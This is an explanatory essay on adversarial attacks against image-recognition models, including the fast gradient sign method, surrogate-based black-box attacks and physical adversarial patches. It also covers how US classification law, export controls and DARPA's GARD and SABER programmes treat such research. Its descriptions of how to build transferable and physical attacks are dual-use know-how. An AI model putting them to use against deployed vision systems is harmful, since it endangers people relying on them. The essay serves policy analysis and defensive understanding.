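# Open research on adversarial attacks and military secrecy

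## How attacks on image-recognition models work

An adversarial attack on an image-recognition model is a deliberate change to an image, or to the scene in front of a camera, that makes the model return a wrong answer. Researchers at universities and technology companies have published such attacks openly since 2013, often with the code. Armed forces use similar models to pick out vehicles and people in images from drones, satellites and ground cameras, and they keep many details of those systems secret. This raises the questions of whether it is useful for a government to keep weaknesses secret when anyone can read about them, what an adversary gains from the published research, and whether a secret model built on a public design has the same faults. The answers depend a good deal on how the attacks work, especially on how much an attacker has to know about the model.

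### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, which programmers usually rescale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An image classifier turns that grid into a single label, such as "truck". Most of the early attack research concerns one type of classifier, the convolutional neural network (CNN). *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) dates the rise of CNNs to a record result on a hard recognition task in 2012.

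The first layer of a CNN slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a little grid of numbers, perhaps three by three. At every position, the computer multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. A filter with negative numbers on its left and positive ones on its right gives a large sum wherever dark pixels on the left meet light ones on the right, so the output is a map of vertical edges. The next layer slides its own filters over those maps and picks up combinations of edges, and many layers later the maps respond to things like wheels or windows. The last layers combine everything into one score per class and convert the scores into probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability.

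The numbers in the filters are weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes a network as a chain of functions, F(x) = fₙ(θₙ, … f₂(θ₂, f₁(θ₁, x))), where x is the image and each θ stands for the weights of one layer. During training, developers feed in many images with known labels. A quantity called the loss measures how far the output is from the right label, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss. The weights stay fixed once training ends.

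A network's architecture is the layout of its layers, and it is separate from the weights. A developer can train a public architecture from scratch, or start from somebody else's pretrained weights and continue training on a narrower set of pictures, which is known as fine-tuning. A military developer whose own pictures are secret can do either.

A classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, which is of limited use when a drone's camera frame holds three trucks, a barn and a line of trees. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a class and a confidence score, so it can go wrong in more ways. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists separate measures for the share of objects a detector misses after an attack, the rise in false detections, and the fall in mean average precision, a standard score that reflects both location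 and label. The first measure presumably matters most to somebody trying to hide a vehicle.

### The fast gradient sign method

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They took photographs that AlexNet, an early and influential CNN, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would move each one to a label of their choosing while keeping every pixel within its normal range. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one figure AlexNet labels a column of quite different photographs "ostrich", although to a person each looks the same as before. (Biggio and colleagues published related attacks the same year, and later papers often cite both.)

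That search was expensive to run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

- x is the original image and x′ the altered one.
- L is the loss, the same quantity that developers use in training. It grows as the output moves away from the correct label.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It contains one number per pixel, giving how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone; here the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image.
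- sign(…) throws away the size of each of those numbers and keeps only its direction, +1 or −1.
- ε (epsilon) is the size of the step, and so the most that any pixel can change.

In words, the attacker brightens by ε each pixel where brightening raises the loss, and darkens by ε each pixel where darkening does.

It is not obvious that such small steps should matter, and a linear classifier shows why they can. Suppose it takes greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, so 10,000 in all. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. A positive total means "vehicle" and a negative one means "no vehicle". Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let a clean picture of a vehicle score 0.5. To raise the loss the attacker has to lower the score, which means darkening each pixel with a positive weight and brightening each pixel with a negative one. With ε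 = 0.01, each pixel contributes a drop of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. That is nothing much, but there are 10,000 of them, and together they shift the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1. The score goes from 0.5 to −0.5 and the label flips, although no pixel moved by more than 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. (An ε just above 0.005 would already have been enough.)

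Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that if the weights have average size m and the image has n pixels, the score can shift by ε·m·n. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if the change to each one stays tiny. If every pixel in the example instead moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically shift by only about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attack achieves. This is why a model can classify a grainy picture correctly but fail on a picture altered by a much fainter, computed pattern.

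The same paper includes real cases like this example. A linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of them before the attack and 99% after it. A neural network's error rate on handwritten digits rose from about 1% to 89.4% when the digits were altered, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Those tests used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, which people tolerate easily on digits that are almost pure black and white. For a photograph, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, another well-known CNN.

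Whether the linear example explains the behaviour of deep networks is less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers build deep networks out of nearly linear pieces to make them easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test that produced evidence against this idea. Between the clean image and the altered one, the network's output passed through many different linear pieces, more densely than along random directions. The example is exact for linear classifiers but is best treated as a rough intuition for other networks. The method works on deep networks whether or not this explanation is right.

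### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute ∇L. A white-box attack is made with full knowledge of the target model, including its weights. A black-box attack is made without access to the target's weights, design or training data. If only white-box attacks worked, keeping a military model's weights secret would be most of the defence it needed.

Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair share of the images they altered to mislead one network also misled networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on entirely different pictures. When an attack built on one model works against another, researchers say that it transfers. Papernot and colleagues' explanation is that two networks trained for the same task end up with similar decision boundaries, so a change that moves an image across the boundary in one often does so in the other.

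Transfer lets an attacker get around secrecy by using a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker trains or downloads and can therefore inspect in full. Papernot and colleagues gave the first practical demonstration against a remote network the attacker knew nothing about. In their procedure, the attacker collects a few images of the right sort (ten of each digit is enough for handwritten digits) and picks any architecture suited to images. The attacker sends the images to the target, records the labels it returns, and trains the surrogate on the labelled images. The attacker then makes new images by slightly changing the existing ones in the directions where the surrogate's output changes fastest, because the surrogate most needs correcting there. The target labels these too, and the cycle repeats. Finally, the attacker runs a white-box method, such as the fast gradient sign method,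 on the surrogate and sends the resulting images to the target.

An online classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of the images they built this way. The choice of layers in the surrogate made relatively little difference. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow then refined the training of the surrogate and attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google using only 800 queries. One of the six people behind the MetaMind attack, Ananthram Swami, was at the US Army Research Laboratory, so military research was contributing to the open literature almost from the start.

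The term "black-box" covers different kinds of attack. The MetaMind attack needed no inside knowledge, but it did need the target's responses to queries. Akhtar and colleagues separate such query-based attacks from "zero-knowledge" ones, in which the attacker gets no responses. An attacker may also have partial knowledge of the target, for instance of its architecture but not its weights. Guo and colleagues call this a grey-box attack, while Akhtar and colleagues count it as a restricted form of white-box attack.

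An adversary can seldom send hundreds of test pictures to another country's targeting system and read the labels it returns. The adversary usually has to guess which public model the secret one resembles, download that model as a surrogate, build the attack on it, and hope the attack transfers to the secret model. How often this succeeds presumably depends on how similar the two models are.

### From altered files to altered objects

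Adding ε to pixel values means editing an image file. Akhtar and colleagues define a digital attack as one that assumes full access to the model's digital input, and note that most published attacks are digital. A physical attack alters the scene with paint, stickers or a printed sheet before the camera captures it. People on the ground who want to mislead a drone's detector can use only physical attacks unless they break into the video link.

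The move from file to scene is a real obstacle. A faint pattern works only if it reaches the network more or less intact, and a new viewing angle, a change in the light or ordinary camera noise can spoil it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, cite earlier tests in which standard adversarial examples stopped working after minor transformations. Their remedy was to put the disturbances into the calculation. Rather than raise the probability of the wrong label for one fixed image, they raised its average over many random versions of the image, maximising

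E[log P(target label | t(x′))]

where t is a random disturbance, such as a rotation, a change of scale or different lighting, and E stands for the average over all of them. A further term penalised visible differences from the original. For solid objects, t also included drawing the object from a random viewpoint, so that the calculation produced a set of surface colours and not a flat picture.

They then 3D-printed a turtle with those colours and photographed it 100 times from a wide range of viewpoints. InceptionV3, a standard CNN whose pretrained weights are public, labelled it a rifle, a target they had picked at random, in 82 of the photographs. It gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in 2. They also coloured a baseball so that the network would label it an espresso, which worked in 59 of 100 photographs. Both were white-box attacks, since the team had the weights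 of the network that classified the photographs.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed a conspicuous, colourful sticker, called an adversarial patch, rather than trying to hide the attack. They used the same method of averaging over random positions, sizes and rotations, and also averaged over random background photographs. When they photographed a banana on a table, the network VGG16 labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker beside the banana, the network labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had computed this patch against five public networks at once, including VGG16. The patch also had some effect on a phone app whose inner workings they could not access, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

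The patch was unusual because it did not depend on the scene. Someone can compute it without knowing where it will be used, and people who don't understand how it works can still use it. Brown and colleagues pointed out that someone could make such an attack offline and then share it widely, and they printed a copy at the end of the paper for readers to try.

They also gave a reason why detectors might be harder to mislead in this way. A classifier is trained with one correct label per picture, even when the picture contains several things, so it learns to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. A detector labels each region separately, so they expected it to label the patch a toaster and still find the banana. Researchers have since published attacks on detectors, as Akhtar and colleagues record, but an attacker has to compute those specifically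 for detectors.

### What anyone can download

The literature on adversarial examples has grown very large. Carlini (2018), a security researcher who kept a running list of the papers, put the total above 1,000 on a page he last updated in November 2019. Akhtar and colleagues counted more than 3,000 new papers between their 2018 and 2021 surveys. Carlini's list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to *New pages*, a notice from a research group at Waseda University in Tokyo that has continued the count.

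The continuation by Waseda University adds 2,806 papers up to 1 September 2026. This figure can't simply be added to the count from Carlini's list, because a program trained on that list selects the newer papers and includes anything it scores at 40% or higher. Many of the recent titles also concern language models rather than images. But the 226 papers listed for August 2026 include physical attacks on systems that detect people in thermal images and on detectors for remote-sensing imagery, both of which are close to military uses.

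Attackers can use ready-made code and data instead of building an attack from the papers. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a free toolbox in which the fast gradient sign method is a single function call. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) is a dataset of ready-made patches, optimised against several networks at once so that they are more likely to work on others. For *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), a study mainly about explaining what classifiers do, researchers made minor changes to existing patch code to produce 50,000 pictures with adversarial patches, then published the pictures and the command that generates them. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents an open-source framework that automates robustness testing. Because it tests models by attacking them, it is also of some use to attackers.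 Models to practise on are public too. The turtle attack needed only one standard network with published weights, and the toaster sticker needed only five such networks.

When a flaw in ordinary software is published, developers usually patch it, which makes the flaw less useful to attackers. For flaws in image-recognition models, there is mostly no reliable repair. Adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training images, does help. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Carlini, in *yet another broken defense*, counts more than 30 published defences that he has broken himself, and *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even the "toy" problem of resisting small pixel changes as largely unsolved. The version for a 2026 machine-learning conference keeps that judgement. An attack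 published years ago may therefore still work against a model trained this year, unless something about the model or its surroundings happens to prevent it.

### Four positions on what should follow

In the debate over secrecy, the two factual questions people disagree about most are whether a secret model inherits the weaknesses of the public model it is based on, and whether adversaries use the open literature.

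One proposal is to keep general attack methods public and classify only what testers learn about particular fielded systems. Advocates of free publication want researchers to release attacks of every kind, because defenders cannot prepare for weaknesses they have never heard of. Others would withhold some attack research, at least where a paper would give an opponent a working method they could not easily have developed alone. Some think the whole argument matters less than it seems, because attacks that succeed in a laboratory rarely work on a battlefield, where distance, weather and mixed sensors interfere.

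## What is classified and what is not

An attack method that independent academics publish is not classified in the United States, and the government has almost no legal means to classify it. A finding that the method defeats a particular military system can be classified. The toaster sticker, for instance, is in a public paper that includes a printable copy. If army testers fixed a similar pattern to the roof of a truck and found that a certain reconnaissance drone no longer detected the truck from 300 metres, officials could mark the test report Secret. The instructions for making the pattern would remain on the internet.

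Whether information is classified depends on who produced it and what it is about. US law does not separate methods from findings as such, and a government laboratory that invents a new attack can often classify the attack itself.

### The conditions for classifying something

Officials classify information under Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). Under section 1.1 they may do so only if all of these conditions hold:

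1. The person deciding has "original classification authority", the power to classify something for the first time. The president, the vice president and agency heads have it, along with officials who have received it by designation or written delegation.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had somebody produce it.
3. The information belongs to at least one of eight categories in section 1.4.
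4. The official concludes that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The ownership condition protects independent researchers. When a university team downloads a public network, computes a patch against it and writes up the result without government money, the government has neither produced the information nor gained control of it. Officials therefore have no power to classify the paper, even if they are right to think it dangerous.

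This protection is weaker when government money or staff are involved. A researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory co-wrote the paper on attacking MetaMind's classifier, so the government arguably produced part of it. That part would probably have met the ownership condition, and officials could then have classified it if it had also met the other conditions.

A grant also changes a researcher's duties. Under section 1.3(e), a contractor or grantee who produces information they believe needs classifying must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A professor with an agency grant who discovers that her adversarial patch defeats an army drone is therefore supposed to hand the result over, while a colleague with no government funding could publish the same result immediately. The duty depends on what the grantee believes,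 so it doesn't apply to a grantee who has no idea which detector the army uses.

Category (g) in section 1.4 fits best, as it covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" relating to national security. The test report on the truck clearly falls within it. Category (a), on weapons systems and military operations, would often apply as well. Category (e) is wider and covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security. It could include a new attack from a government laboratory even if nobody had yet tried it on a fielded system.

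The expected damage also sets the classification level. Officials use Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To show damage from the truck report, an official only has to describe an opponent printing the pattern. Damage is harder to show for a government memo that repeats a public paper, because the opponent can already read the paper. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify information is supposed to leave it unclassified, though the order expressly rules out enforcing this in court. People with authorised access can challenge a classification inside the government, and the order encourages them to, but an outside researcher normally doesn't know there is anything to challenge.

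Officials must also set a date or event that ends the secrecy. If they can't fix an earlier one, the standard period is 10 years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. A test result from 2026 could stay secret until 2036 or 2051, by which time the developer may have retrained the detector many times. Officials could instead end the secrecy when the model is retired, but that would be sensible only if later models didn't have the same fault.

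### Basic research, compilations and released material

Section 1.7 bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". The early papers on ostriches, handwritten digits and a 3D-printed turtle would easily qualify for this protection. A government-funded study of how to hide armoured vehicles from aerial cameras would get less protection, because it is plainly related to national security. Independent authors don't need the protection, because the ownership condition already excludes their work from classification.

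The same section forbids classifying anything to hide inefficiency or spare an agency embarrassment. This rule is difficult to enforce for image-recognition systems. A report that a costly detector fails when someone tapes a printed sheet to a truck is embarrassing, but it also reveals a real vulnerability. The programme office therefore has a lawful reason to classify the report whatever its motives, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did so to protect security or to avoid embarrassment.

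The rule on compilations matters more for systems that developers build on public models. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that none of the facts reveals alone. In an invented example, a public paper reports that a certain detector architecture misses vehicles with a certain pattern on them, a contractor's job advertisement mentions experience with that architecture, and a press release names the drone the contractor is working on. None of these facts is secret. If a government analyst combines them and writes that the drone probably misses vehicles with the pattern, an official can classify that conclusion. Officials can't classify the same conclusion when a blogger draws it from the same sources, because the blogger's writing doesn't belong to the government.

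Taking back something already released is difficult. An agency may reclassify information that it declassified and released only if several things are true:

- The agency head personally approves it in writing, document by document, as necessary to prevent significant and demonstrable damage.
- The agency can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.
- The agency promptly reports the step to the National Security Advisor and to the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system.

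Strictly, this covers material that was once classified, and most official attack software never was. But the recovery requirement points to a practical problem with any such release, because no agency can quietly collect the copies of a program once people have put them on computers around the world.

Classified information that is disclosed without permission stays classified, even if identical information has appeared in newspapers. An academic's independent discovery is not a leak, so this rule doesn't strictly decide what should happen when a university paper matches a secret test result. Officials could still argue that confirming the match would help an opponent, who would otherwise have only a paper about a public model and a guess about the military one.

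Most people who mark documents have no original classification authority. They apply a security classification guide, which states which facts about a programme are classified and at what level. In practice, the line between an open method and a secret finding therefore depends on the guide's wording. The Federation of American Scientists, which has long studied government secrecy, counted more than two thousand such guides in use when President Obama signed the order, and described them as the system's detailed operating instructions. A hypothetical guide for a drone with an image detector might list the fact that the drone recognises vehicles as unclassified, and its detection rate against named countermeasures as Secret. Real guides contain distinctions of this kind.

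The 2009 order appears to be still in force without amendment. ISOO (2026) cited it as the authority for a 17 August 2026 notice on appeals, and in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, its director names the order as the text that defines the rules. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, describes its work on structural reform in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), but describes no replacement for the order.

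A newer executive order applies a similar approach to commercial AI. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models carry out cyber operations. Private companies develop the models, and many people outside government use similar ones, but the government's own measurements are secret.

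### Research that the Pentagon pays for

The government can classify what it pays for, so agencies could classify a good deal of university research if they used that power freely. A Cold War policy, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), restrains them. The White House issued it in 1985 as the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It concerns "fundamental research", which is basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as opposed to proprietary research or the design and production of products.

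The Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 because Soviet-bloc intelligence services were collecting American technology, partly from universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson had studied the problem in 1982. It found that a lot of technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, and that open scientific communication had contributed little. The administration concluded that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research, agencies were to classify it. They were to decide whether to do so before awarding a grant, and to review their grants periodically afterwards.

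Under the policy, an agency that funds a study of adversarial patches can either classify it, which requires paperwork and justification, or let the researchers publish. The policy was meant to stop agencies from leaving work unclassified and then pressuring researchers to keep quiet about it.

The Defense Department restated the policy in a memo of 24 May 2010 (Federation of American Scientists, 2010). In it Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, promised that the department would place no other restrictions on unclassified fundamental research. He also told programme managers not to design awards in ways that would bring them under export controls, and not to manage fundamental research in ways that would limit publication or the involvement of foreign researchers.

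Critics of the policy have pointed to its exceptions. NSDD-189 exempts restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export-control law is statutory, so an agency can in principle restrict research through export controls without classifying it. Carter's memo has a broader exception, for whatever federal statutes, regulations or executive orders require, and the executive branch writes the regulations and orders itself. Six months after the memo, a separate executive order set up a government-wide system for "controlled unclassified information" (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified. NSDD-189 was supposed to keep this sort of middle category away from fundamental research. How much harm the exceptions do depends on whether managers follow Carter's other instruction and keep their awards free of these rules.

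The Pentagon's recent measures mostly restrict whom researchers work with, not what they publish. *Emil Michael Announces Key Actions to Safeguard DOW-Funded Research* (Edwards, 2026) describes a memo that bars funding to certain companies linked to the Chinese military and expands vetting and spot checks. *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (Mondaq, 2026) covers an order to universities to audit their foreign collaborations by 31 August. It also describes a ban by Congress on the department funding, without a waiver, fundamental research in collaboration with any of 130 listed institutions, most of them in China. An American group with Pentagon funding can openly publish a new attack on object detectors, but generally can't use the grant to develop it with a colleague at a listed Chinese university.

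### Export controls, patents and nuclear data

Export controls apply to privately held information as well as the government's own. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and related technical data. Giving controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export under both sets of regulations.

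Both sets of rules exclude published information and fundamental research, so a paper on adversarial patches and its publicly posted code are normally outside them. An unpublished program that computes patterns against a particular missile's seeker could well be controlled technical data, and an engineer who emailed it to a friend abroad without a licence could be committing a crime. Researchers generally lose the exclusion for fundamental research if they accept restrictions on publication for reasons of national security. If a university agrees to let the Pentagon approve its papers, even its unclassified results may therefore be subject to export control until they are published.

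Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. The office can do this even if the government has no property interest in the invention, and it can renew the order every year. But it can only do so after someone applies for a patent, and academics who work on adversarial examples usually publish without applying. A company that wanted to patent adversarial camouflage for vehicles would be more likely to receive an order.

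Information about nuclear weapons is the main exception to the ownership condition. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines as "Restricted Data" all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the act to obtain a temporary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other people published similar material, so the courts never settled how far the act applies to private writing.

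No equivalent statute covers attacks on AI systems. Congress would have to pass one, and it would face First Amendment objections. It would also come after thousands of papers on adversarial examples had been made public, whereas in the 1940s nearly everyone who knew how to build a nuclear weapon worked for a government.

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 applies mainly to officials, government contractors and people who pass on their leaks, so it does not cover an academic's own discovery about a public model. British export rules also exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, and the Patents Act 1977 provides for secrecy directions much like the American ones. China's rules extend further into private work. Its law on state secrets, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence, and requires state bodies to protect "work secrets" that fall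 short of state secrets. Separate rules in force since September 2021 restrict the publication of flaws in network products before the vendor has a fix, and bar people from giving details of undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the vendor. Those rules were written for ordinary hardware and software, and it is unclear whether a pattern that misleads an image detector counts as such a flaw.

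### One open programme and one secret one

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, has run programmes on both sides of the American line. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was about defending AI models against adversarial attacks in general. In December 2021 DARPA (2021) announced that its researchers had put their main products in a public repository. The teams came from IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, the non-profit MITRE and a contractor called Two Six Technologies. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four items as available to the broader research community:

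- Armory is a testbed that runs known attacks against a defence under repeatable conditions.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library that predates GARD and that the programme extended. It covers evasion (altering the input), poisoning (corrupting the training data), extraction (copying a model) and inference (learning private facts about its training data).
- APRICOT is a dataset for studying physical adversarial patches against object detectors.
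- A self-study collection from Google contains defences that are known to be broken, so that researchers can practise finding out why.

These releases included working attacks. Bruce Draper, the programme's manager, said in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that the toolbox gives developers "all the standard attacks" so they can test their own systems. He also said that "all the research done under GARD is open source, public, available to everyone". Foreign groups could take part, and some of IBM's team was in Ireland. None of the four items on DARPA's list is about a named military system.

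Draper favoured open research for several reasons. Civilian developers needed the defences too, because an adversary could paralyse a city by making self-driving cars crash, without touching a military target. Countries also buy software from one another, and a secure American product is of limited use when connected to an insecure foreign one. Finally, he expected attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other, and wanted a large community ready to respond to each new attack.

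The tools remained available after DARPA's funding ended, which Draper had expected in 2024. Anyone can install *armory-library*, which packages techniques from the programme, with a single command. The armed forces also use the open work. JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* documents a set of testing tools selected from ART for a Pentagon programme that builds test software for AI. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, the Pentagon always meant military developers to be among GARD's users, and planned a related programme more specific to the military.

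Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) has very different rules. DARPA's *SABER* page describes a plan to build an AI red team, a group authorised to attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team would target the types of self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. DARPA started the programme because nobody had shown how much the published attacks matter in operational conditions.

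DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a list of answers to prospective contractors, describes the programme's secrecy rules. SABER is a "Secret collateral" programme, meaning it is classified Secret but without the extra access lists that protect the most sensitive projects. It has its own security classification guide, which bidders had to request. A lead contractor had to be able to store Secret material before winning the award, and everyone at the week-long field exercises needs at least a Secret clearance.

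DARPA also treats SABER as non-fundamental research, which takes it outside the protection of NSDD-189. Contractors must get DARPA's approval before submitting any paper for publication. When a university asked whether its researchers could do fundamental research under a subcontract, free of publication limits, DARPA repeated that the review would apply. The principal investigator should be a US citizen with a clearance. Foreign professors and students may take part if they are permanent residents or otherwise count as "US persons", but their university needs a plan to keep them away from the classified parts.

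The programme is only partly secret. DARPA expected contractors could do "a good amount" of the research between exercises in unclassified settings. A US citizen without a clearance might be able to contribute to that unclassified work, if the guide allows it.

SABER is a partial exception to the pattern of open methods and secret findings. DARPA wants "generic" attacks, which work against a variety of systems, and it accepts techniques classified up to Secret. It also considers ways to attack an adversary's AI-equipped drones to be within scope. The red team may therefore keep some new methods secret, including ones the United States would like to use itself. The order allows this because the government pays for the work and category (g) covers capabilities as well as vulnerabilities.

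### The case for open methods and secret findings

One argument for keeping methods open but findings about fielded systems secret is based on how useful each would be to an opponent. Opponents can already read a published method, so classifying the government's copy protects nothing and hinders American developers who need the method to test their own models.

A finding about a fielded system is much more useful to an adversary who can't query the system and would otherwise have to guess which of many published attacks will work. Suppose 2 of 40 printed patterns would hide a truck from a certain drone. An adversary who picks a pattern at random has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing one that works. A leaked test report raises this to near certainty, although it adds no new method. Even if all 40 patterns failed, the report would be useful because the adversary could give up on patterns and buy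 smoke generators.

Draper's comparison with cryptography supports the same view. Cryptographers publish their ciphers, invite everybody to attack them, and keep only the keys secret. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in the 1880s that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a description of it. In this analogy, attack and defence methods correspond to the cipher, and the details of a fielded model, including its known faults, correspond to the key.

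The analogy with cryptography is useful but makes AI security look better than it is. A cipher that survives years of public attack deserves some trust, but image models still lack a reliable defence. A key is also easy to replace, and the new one is independent of the old, whereas retraining a model may not remove its faults. Draper himself noted that cryptographers can relate the length of a key to the security it gives, and that his own field had no equivalent. The comparison therefore gives good reasons to publish methods, but less reason to think that publication will make image models as dependable as modern ciphers.

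There is also a practical argument for keeping the secret part small. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that Deputy Secretary Feinberg complained in a memo of 5 October 2026 of "incorrect classifications" that slow innovation and leave data stuck in separate systems. The Air Force had already acknowledged high error rates and frequent overclassification. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper argues that overclassification deprives citizens and lawmakers of insight into what the government does. An organisation that struggles to mark its own documents correctly would probably do badly at sorting thousands of academic papers a year into safe and dangerous ones. Deciding whether a report names a fielded system and a way to defeat it is much more manageable.

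### Where the division breaks down

The most serious difficulty is that a public result can contain the secret finding. If a developer builds a military detector on a public architecture, or starts from public pretrained weights, then a paper on the faults of the public model may also describe faults of the military one, even if its authors don't know the military system exists. Officials cannot classify that paper, so classifying the matching test report may protect very little. How often faults carry over is a factual question, but if they often do, the information most worth protecting is which public model the developer started from. An opponent who learns this can download the same model and test all 40 patterns on it.

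Keeping that fact secret is hard because developers have to recruit staff, buy components and brief bidders. SABER's unclassified answers are a mild example. DARPA told contractors they could reasonably assume that a drone in the programme would run a small recognition model on graphics processors, with no generative AI. The contractors' published questions mention optical and thermal cameras on the aircraft, and laser scanners and radar among the likely sensors on the ground vehicles. These public details concern test systems and name no architecture, but they narrow the choice of surrogate.

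The red team's own contractors may face a similar problem. DARPA promised them only "general information" about the systems before a test, and said that the government might supply a surrogate system but that they should be ready to use their own. The exercises then give the team different levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none, to measure the effect of secrecy. If attacks built on the contractors' surrogates worked nearly as well as attacks built with full access, secrecy about the model would provide little protection. But the results could be classified, because they would be findings about military systems.

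The division also cuts open researchers off from evidence they need. Someone without a clearance can read about thousands of attacks but can't find out which ones threaten a real system. DARPA complained on its GARD page that existing evaluations of robustness often use simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security. Secret testing could produce better measures, but the universities that do most of the basic work would not see the results. Their researchers might spend years defending against a patch that fails when the camera is 50 metres up, while neglecting a more mundane problem that cleared testers see every week. Citizenship widens the gap, since GARD was open to foreign teams but SABER's field exercises exclude people who can't get a clearance.

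Civilian developers may lose out in the same way. Suppose a red team discovers a generic attack that works on military vehicles and would work equally well on self-driving cars. Under the conditions in section 1.1, officials must consider the damage that disclosure would do, but not the damage that secrecy would do. A later section of the order, on declassification, allows for exceptional cases in which the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for protection. But carmakers would have to wait for an official to notice that their case is exceptional, because they can't ask for a fix to a fault they don't know about.

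Part of this is avoidable under the existing rules. When only a small part of a document is classified, the order directs officials to put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable, so the rest can circulate. A red team could publish a general lesson, such as that printed patterns stop working beyond a certain viewing angle, and keep the system names and distances in the addendum. University groups would then at least know to stop testing their patches on photographs taken head-on.

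## The case for publishing attack methods

Advocates of free publication start from Kerckhoffs's principle, which is also behind Draper's comparison with cryptography. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) quotes Kerckhoffs's 1883 requirement that a military cipher system "should be able to be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". For an image detector, a drone that comes down behind enemy lines with the model's weights in its onboard computer is roughly equivalent to a captured cipher machine. A designer who follows Kerckhoffs assumes the opponent will get those weights, and so wants a model that withstands white-box attacks.

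Kerckhoffs was advising designers, and his rule doesn't require anybody to publish an attack. The argument for publishing attacks starts from the fact that engineers can't prove a complicated system has no flaws. The best reason to trust one is therefore that many capable people have tried to break it and failed. They can try properly only if they know how the system works, and other people can learn from their attempts only if they publish them.

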